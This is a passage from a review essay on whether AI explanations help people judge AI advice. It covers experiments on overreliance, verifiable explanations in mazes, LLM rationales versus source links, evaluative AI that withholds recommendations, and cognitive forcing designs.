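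The extra time did not reliably help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For experienced participants, the figures were 51% and 37%. These subgroups are small, and the text and bar charts were shown in the second round, which used a different AI from the first, so differences from the results with no explanation may partly reflect the change of AI.

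### Scrutiny and trust in the same experiment

An explanation could make people both more critical and more trusting, and these effects could partly cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the two effects, drawing on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, effortless thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. An explanation might prompt slow thinking by revealing something the user had overlooked. It might also encourage fast thinking by making the AI seem competent or the user feel less responsible for the result.

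In their experiment, 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. On each of 12 questions, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. About half of them also saw feature attributions. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

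Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency related to switching from a right answer to a wrong one, and from a wrong answer to a right one. The table gives their standardised estimates. The indirect figures in the last column are products of the coefficients they report.

| Route from perceived transparency | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
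|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 | +0.029 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 | +0.062 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 | +0.083 |
| Total | +0.173 | +0.174 |

Matschak and colleagues interpret the first column to mean that transparency itself protects people from bad advice, but that the trust and the shift of responsibility that come with it more than undo the protection. They add that the individual routes to helpful switches were too weak to distinguish from chance, and conclude that explanations increase reliance without helping people see when it is warranted.

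Overall, people who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, and about equally from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This suggests that they were simply persuaded.

Neither reading shows that the explanations caused the switching. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and seeing them had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones. In a sample of 200, either could easily be chance. People rated trust and responsibility after the task, so those who had followed the AI a lot may have rated it highly for that reason. The evidence for greater scrutiny is weaker still. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches, and the relationship turned negative only once the researchers adjusted for trust and responsibility. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how carefully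 people were thinking.

### The argument for abandoning explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want researchers to give up on explaining black boxes to users. The paper has nearly 50 authors from universities and technology companies. They accept that explanation methods help developers find faults, but they object to explanations that a second, simpler model generates after the fact to win a user's trust.

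Part of their argument is logical. Like Rudin, they point out that a second model that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches only partly, they argue, somebody must explain how the two relate, which requires a third model, and so on without end. The need for a third model doesn't follow, because an incomplete account can be useful without a further account of what it omits, just as people can find their way with a street map that leaves out most of a city.

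They also list five assumptions of the field that they call false. The fifth is that explanations can calibrate trust, or bring a user's trust into line with how reliable the system is. Rejecting that assumption is the strongest form of the persuasion argument, but much of the evidence they offer for it is weaker than they suggest.

People who argue that explanations mainly persuade rely most on Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, and say it found that people take explanations as a general signal of competence. The sentence they quote comes from the paper's introduction and describes earlier research by others. In the experiment, people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that misidentified it a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation picked the right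 ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. But no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the bad advice alone might have misled just as many people.

They also cite a neuroradiology study as clinical evidence that fluent explanations from GPT-4 led clinicians to defer to wrong recommendations. *Beyond the Hype* (Talebi, Tong and Mofrad, 2023) tested the older GPT-3.5 on about 4,700 requests for brain and head scans. A radiologist reviewed the model's explanations, and the methods include no measure of whether clinicians followed its advice. If anything, the study supports the other side, because the researchers found systematic faults by reading the explanations of wrong answers, such as errors about which scan covers which part of the anatomy.

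A third piece of evidence is an experiment in which 457 clinicians became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations. Afroogh and colleagues do not report how accurate clinicians were with the same biased advice but no explanation, so the advice alone may explain the whole drop.

The paper does cite better evidence elsewhere, including the apartment experiments and a 2025 study in which explanations from LLMs made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. This evidence supports the claim that explanations often fail to calibrate trust. The paper's stronger claim, that it is a mistake to hope explanations can calibrate trust, would need evidence from many kinds of explanation, users and tasks.

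The paper proposes instead that experts test and certify systems, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works. A loan officer would learn from certification how often the system is right, but not whether it is right about this applicant, which the explanation was meant to show. The paper partly concedes this when it recommends that interfaces ask users why a particular recommendation might be wrong.

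### Why persuasion may be a benefit

The best reply to the persuasion argument is that explanations may persuade people without harming their decisions. Most AI systems that people use for advice are right more often than they are wrong, and people often reject good advice. In the student experiment, when someone's first answer was wrong and the AI offered the right one, the person refused to switch about half the time, so a push towards the AI would have helped them.

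As with the loan system, extra agreement raises accuracy if the AI is right often enough. If an explanation raises the chance that people follow advice by the same amount whether the advice is good or bad, the gains and losses cancel only if the AI is right half the time, like the one Matschak and colleagues built.

This reply justifies explanations as a way to raise average accuracy. The FDA's criterion and the AI Act have a different purpose, which is to ensure that someone can recognise a bad recommendation and override it. An officer whom explanations have made more likely to accept recommendations is worse at that job, even if the bank makes more money.

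Still, the reply means that critics have to show that people follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation than when it comes alone. Higher trust and more agreement are not objections by themselves. Some evidence points the other way. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied how ordinary people understand radiology reports. In cases that both the participants and the AI had got wrong, participants shifted to the right judgement when they saw the explanation for the AI's wrong answer.

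## The case that explanations help only when they make checking easier

Explanations helped people notice an AI's errors in some experiments and made the errors harder to notice in others. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue that the difference depends on whether an explanation lets people check that the AI's advice is correct with less effort than solving the problem themselves. On this view, some explanations protect users from errors, while others merely persuade them. They limit the claim to people deciding individual cases, and accept that other kinds of explanation help developers find faults in a model.

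### Marked routes and word weights

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take a very long time to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

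Suppose an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise might show accurately why the AI made its mistake, but the reader would have to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. On other tasks, highlighting can make checking easier. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the AI's answer.

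Fok and Weld therefore think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the route afterwards. The weights in the apartment experiments were perfectly faithful, but they only let people check the model's arithmetic, not whether an apartment would sell for the predicted price.

An explanation that lets people check an AI's answer may help them even when the AI is much less accurate than they are. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy. Explanations that merely persuaded them to agree with the AI more often would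 lower their accuracy, because the AI is usually wrong.

Many checks are incomplete. A valid route proves that a maze has a way through, but if the route is invalid, there may still be another. A route to one of three exits proves very little about which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though users could compare only the routes shown and would have to trust that there were no shorter ones.

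They also predict that showing 90% of a route would help, since it would still save most of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for shortest paths and 210 who corrected short texts, and reports that these explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. However, the experiments were based on the idea that a gap in the explanation would make people think harder, so the result doesn't show that saving effort caused the improvement.

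To support their claim, Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations, when people had only the AI's advice and confidence scores.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves, already knowing the results, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they say that the explanations in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did not allow verification, although users could spot some of the AI's errors from them. People in that experiment did not outperform the AI, so classifying its explanations as allowing verification would break the pattern.

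### What a check costs and what it is worth

An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics to predict when they will. In this model, people weigh the effort of solving the task or checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting the advice. Overreliance is then partly a choice that depends on effort and reward, and not simply an unavoidable bias.

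Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple version of the idea is that people check when

share of advice that is wrong × share of errors a check reveals × value of a right answer > effort of checking

Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check reveals 90% of the errors, and a correct answer pays 50 cents. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. A user will skip the check if the effort feels equivalent to losing 15 cents, but will make it if the effort feels equivalent to losing 5 cents. This assumes that people who find an error can correct it without further effort and that checking never leads them to reject good advice. In a real maze, someone who rejects the AI's exit still has to find the right one, so 9 cents is probably too high.

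According to this model, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it brings the effort of checking from above 9 cents to below it. The costs in this table are invented:

| Task and explanation | Effort without the explanation | Effort with it | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, marked route | 3 cents | 2 cents | None, since the user checks anyway |
| Hard maze, marked route | 15 cents | 5 cents | The user starts to check |
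| Hard maze, route in words | 15 cents | 14 cents | None, since the user still doesn't check |

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier work. In one experiment with law-school test questions, for instance, the AI's written argument may have been so hard to follow that it saved people little effort.

In this model, people also have less reason to check an AI as it improves. If the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check is worth 0.9 cents, so even the 5-cent check isn't worth the effort. Higher stakes can make checking worthwhile again. At the same error rate, the check is worth 90 cents if a right answer is worth $50. But the person who does the checking may not be the one harmed by an error. A loan officer saves time by skipping a check, but much of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant.

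### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with a total of 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had little reason to expect the AI to be more accurate than they were. They practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

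The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the format of the explanation and the reward. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The explanation either marked the route on the maze or listed the directions beside it ("left, left, up" and so on). Participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer.

The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

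| Change | Maze | People compared | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From advice only to a marked route | Easy | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| From advice only to a marked route | Medium | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| From advice only to a marked route | Hard | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| From written directions to a marked route | Medium | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
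| From written directions to a marked route | Hard | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| From 1 cent to 50 cents per correct answer | Hard | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The marked route clearly reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where it saved the most work, and it also raised accuracy. It made no detectable difference on easy mazes. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes, but the evidence was inconclusive. The written directions contained the same information as the marked route, yet people who saw them relied on wrong advice about as much as people who saw no explanation. In the experiment on pay, which used hard mazes, the marked route again reduced overreliance.

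A smaller exploratory study tried to make errors obvious by turning the rest of the line blue when the AI's route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. The method would be difficult to copy in practice, because the designers knew exactly where each route went wrong. An AI that could detect its own illegal moves could usually avoid them.

In the last study, 76 people chose between solving mazes with advice alone for 100 credits and solving them with advice and an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to measure how much pay people would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more for a marked route than for written directions.

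These experiments are good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes a difficult answer easy to check. They are weaker evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A marked route might help because people notice the line crossing a wall, without deciding to look for errors. The effect of pay is harder to explain that way, because only the reward changed.

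None of these studies directly measured whether people checked the AI's output, which is a common gap. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, while far fewer examined whether they verified its output.

Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because the route shows everything a person needs to judge the answer and the rules are obvious. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature attributions show much less and that real explanations are rarely so complete.

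### Sources and contradictions in LLM answers

An LLM usually answers a factual question with a written rationale, and often with links to sources. Both could help people check the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional LLM that was right half the time. The LLM gave its answer alone, with a rationale, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

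| | Bare answer | Rationale | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (LLM right) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Error-recovery rate (LLM wrong) | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Rationales alone made people agree more with right answers and somewhat more with wrong ones, although the increase for wrong answers is small enough to be chance. Links alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding a rationale to the links cancelled most of the improvement on wrong answers. People in every group rejected few wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

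The best version depends on how often the LLM is right. In the experiment, where it was right 50% of the time, people gave the most correct answers with links alone. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would answer more questions correctly with both than with links alone once the LLM was right more than about 57% of the time, even though they would catch fewer of its errors.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Kim's results only partly support this. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any and 19.5% for people who had no links.

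Overall, links raised error recovery by about 8 percentage points. People opened them in only a quarter of these cases, so clicking can account for only about 3 of those points, even if it caused the whole difference between those who clicked and those who didn't. Perhaps the presence of links made some people more careful. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question.

Three of the LLM's twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the LLM said yes, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader could find this error with one rough division. People recovered from the LLM's error 30.3% of the time when the rationale contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent.

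This fits the claim that easy checks help, but the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. About 70% of people still accepted a wrong answer that the text in front of them contradicted.

### Evidence next to the advice

People may open more sources if doing so takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's advice. They asked 208 people to assess an LLM's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Two documents that the LLM had used were always one click away. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the LLM was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could use the verdict or say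 that the claim needed more research.

This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones:

| | Verdict and certainty score only | With explanation of verdict | With explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used an incorrect verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
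| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People opened less of the evidence when they had a written explanation (last row). The explanations quoted or summarised passages from the documents, so they may have given people enough to judge the verdict with less reading. People may also have skipped some checking because they had an explanation. Either way, they did not become noticeably worse at rejecting incorrect verdicts.

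Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output, but every group had the evidence, so their experiment can't show whether it helped. They also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, so participants didn't have to judge the reliability of sources, a difficult part of ordinary fact-checking. Saying that a claim needs more research is also easier than finding the right answer, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

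In their pilot sessions, participants who had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people pay attention to the AI. People who can answer a question from two short documents may not need the AI's advice.

### Explanations that cite specific clues

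An explanation can also point to the part of the problem that supports the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

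One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI that was 93% confident reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9 can check that the answer should be number 7, nitrogen. The team had already said nitrogen and kept its answer.

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AI answers.

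The 12% figure is an association, since nobody assigned explanations to teams at random. AI systems that cite clues may also give better answers, or they may cite clues more often when the answer is easy to recognise. Explanations also did not seem to drive most decisions. When teams revised their answers, an observer who coded recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between AIs, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge and 4.4% to explanations.

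Gor and colleagues also compared the explanations that accompanied right answers with those that players chose to follow. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI was right. Players were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked highly in both groups. A quoted clue makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make the answer look well supported to someone who doesn't check whether the clue fits.

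### Forecasts that nobody can check in advance

No explanation can prove that a defendant will commit another crime next year. Age and criminal record may help predict it, but so much depends on later events that even perfect reasoning from the file will sometimes give the wrong answer. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should do little to help people make such forecasts. Their review includes three results on predicting reoffending and one on pretrial detention, all with feature attributions. In none of the four did people and AI together do better than either alone.

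That fits their view but is an easy test for it to pass. An explanation could improve on advice alone and still leave people performing worse than the AI, as may have happened in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Highlighted words seemed to reduce underreliance there, even though nobody can verify from a review whether its writer stayed at the hotel. This suggests that an explanation may help a little even when people cannot use it to verify the answer.

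People who cannot check a forecast can still check the reasons given for it. A judge might notice that the AI has counted five previous convictions when the defendant has two. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes reveal a serious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer that relies on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to help only rarely, because the explanation for a wrong answer is often plausible. Explanations for right answers can also be flawed, so a user who notices a flaw may reject good advice. Whether or not the advice was good, that user must then solve the problem from scratch.

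Forecasts also complicate the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical entries and advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice would be appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, although no loan officer could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is more likely than the person to be right.

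People deciding whether to rely on an AI may benefit more from knowing where it tends to fail than from reading its reasons each time. For example, experienced photographers don't need an explanation of each shot to override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, because they know it often gets snow wrong.

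## The case for prompting users to reason instead of defending one answer

Fok and Weld want explanations that make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that for many important decisions, it would be better if the AI didn't recommend an answer. People tend to fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it, and an explanation that defends it does little to help them assess other options.

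### Evaluative AI

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

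Most AI systems that explain their advice recommend one answer and give reasons for it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives users evidence for and against the options they are considering. It can narrow the options to the plausible ones, but the user chooses which to examine and makes the decision.

Miller bases the design on research showing that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Ordinary AI explanations rarely supply that evidence because they mostly present evidence for the AI's recommendation.

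### One skin lesion under both designs

Miller's main example is a doctor who must assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories. Suppose a conventional system recommends a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads. It explains that the lesion is on the patient's back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. A doctor who already suspected this diagnosis has no obvious reason to look further. A doctor who suspected melanoma, which is more dangerous, learns the reasons for the system's diagnosis but gets no help making the case for melanoma.

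An evaluative system would highlight three of the seven categories as plausible, including both of these cancers. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows the same four findings, but also the evidence against that diagnosis: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. Asymmetry and colour change are warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor might examine that option next and compare the two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

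The doctor still depends on the AI for the shortlist and the evidence. If the right diagnosis is one of the four categories the system did not highlight, the doctor may never consider it.

### Deciding without a recommendation

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged from six facts about a house whether its price was low, medium or high. Their system measured how strongly each fact supported each price:

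weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact at this price ÷ probability of the fact at the other prices)

If 60% of expensive houses were well built and only 20% of the others were, good construction would have a weight of log 3. This is evidence for a high price because the weight is positive; a negative weight would be evidence against it.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third, evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

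| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence about one unnamed price | Evidence about all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference in points | 8.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The evaluative group was much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People probably followed fewer wrong answers because the recommendation was hidden, since the second group followed equally few. Seeing the evidence about every price seems to have restored most of the lost agreement with right answers. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

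Evidence could still mislead people. For one house, it strongly favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up study where participants explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices got this house wrong.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The evaluative AI group could press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their squared error, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw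 only the AI's estimate. These differences could be due to chance.

Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened all the evidence in every round. Miller had acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but argued that they would engage more with a tool that gave them control and suited the way they naturally think. This result does not support that argument, although the participants were members of the public making unfamiliar judgements, and Miller had experts in mind.

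The income task also suited the design poorly. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so users had little to explore. Kornowicz's model was also right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, so hiding its recommendation prevented fewer mistakes than in the house experiment.

### Changes that accuracy does not show

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects on how people decide. They had 290 people use an AI that was right 70% of the time to help judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. They then measured separately how well people could distinguish real themes from false ones and how much evidence people needed before saying yes (the criterion).

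The designs did not differ detectably in accuracy or in people's ability to distinguish themes, but they did differ in the criterion, which is how much evidence people needed to make a judgment. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI.

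Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. In a forensic investigation, for example, an analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect will make more false accusations. However, their participants were strongly reluctant to say yes at first (a criterion of 1.16, where 0 is neutral), so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how much worse a false yes is than a missed theme. The result shows that a recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing how many.

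Doctors working under time pressure may benefit from a recommendation as well as the evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians worked without AI, with a display that organised the patient's information, or with the same display and a recommendation at the end.

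With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which could be chance (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant either.

The recommendation itself may account for only part of the benefit. In a third of the cases where a recommendation was due to appear, the clinician had decided and moved on before it did. Clinicians who settled on an answer while the case was still unfolding were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with information alone, even though the two displays had been identical up to that point. Some of that gap may be chance, and some may arise because the 64% excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer.

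Clinicians who saw the recommendation had usually made up their minds already, so it challenged their view. In the 71 cases where they saw a wrong recommendation, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice.

### Cognitive forcing

A less radical approach keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they can accept it. Miller describes this as Bluster pausing before speaking. In the 2021 experiment on replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps:

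- People saw the AI's advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- People gave their own answer first and could then change it.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

They compared these with two ordinary designs that gave people the advice and explanation immediately, one of which also warned them when the AI was uncertain. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

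| | Ordinary explanations | Forcing steps | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Right across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps tripled the error-recovery rate, but people who used them still caught far fewer of these errors than people who never saw the AI's advice. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

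Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that the agreement rate fell from about 72% to 67%. Neither kind of design raised people's accuracy to the AI's 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their trust in the designs and desire to use them were not significantly lower. The claim rests mainly on a correlation in which people who gave lower ratings for trust and preference did better when the AI was wrong. That could mean that people who distrust an AI are less likely to follow its mistakes.

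The benefit may also be uneven. The researchers divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised the share who made the best possible swap from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Both groups became much better at the first part of the task, finding the right ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively). The group that gained more also disliked the forcing steps, while the other group rated both kinds of design about equally.

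Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

The partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reduced overreliance, but less than full explanations did, as Fok and Weld would expect.

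### Asking questions about the AI's reasoning

A system can also ask users questions that make them look for weaknesses themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI first planned the steps it would take. Before reviewing its draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

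The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort, but people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two sets had no clear advantage and may have been counterproductive.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six additions to AI advice in an experiment on meal choices for managing diabetes. Each of 108 people made 20 choices, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of these additions:

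- a written explanation
- an image marking what the AI had relied on
- the AI's confidence
- a request to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's
- questions generated by the AI
- a chart comparing their past accuracy with the AI's

Answering alone first gave people limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the 203 cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, people abandoned the right answer 94 times.

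The AI's questions did not detectably improve accuracy, and people found them harder and less useful than written explanations. But only 18 people tried each addition, and the paper reports in one passage that the questions helped people follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, and in another reports the opposite. Its most consistent positive result is that people made more accurate choices when they saw the AI's confidence.

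### Time, lost agreement and very accurate AI

These designs can slow people down. In the word experiment, people spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision when they explored evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. In the income experiment, evaluative AI added about 10 seconds. The house and trauma experiments found no detectable delay, so the delay depends on the task and on how much extra work the interface creates.

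Miller limits evaluative AI to infrequent, high-stakes decisions where someone is accountable and has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) similarly recommends it for fields such as medicine and law. This limit is sensible, but it excludes much of the routine work for which organisations buy AI. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the best way to make decisions at scale, which could include a bank's ordinary loan applications.

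A second objection is that people who follow less bad advice often follow less good advice too. This matters more when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the rates from the house experiment stayed the same with a model that was right about 95% of houses. Out of 1,000 houses, people using the evaluative design would miss about 63 right answers that they would have accepted from a recommendation, and would avoid only about 10 of the model's errors. Even if they found the right price each time they avoided an error, the evaluative design would produce more correct answers than recommendations would only if the model's accuracy were below about 76%.

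Real users might come to rely more on the evidence from a better model, which would reduce the loss. Designers could also use forcing selectively, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving it for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision considerably. But the system would then need to predict when its advice was likely to be wrong, and a system that could do that might achieve much of the same benefit by showing the user that prediction.

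When an AI is far more accurate than its users and they have no relevant information that it lacks, withholding its answer will usually make their decisions worse. An organisation might still want a doctor or judge to form an independent view, because that person is accountable for the decision, but it would have to accept some extra mistakes.

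## Whether explanations raise accuracy beyond the AI's advice alone

Individual experiments have given conflicting results on whether explanations improve decisions, and many of them were small. Combining experiments in a meta-analysis makes it easier to tell a modest effect from chance. Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People given AI advice with explanations did much better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone.

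### How to read a pooled estimate

Tasks differ in difficulty and in how widely people's scores vary, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

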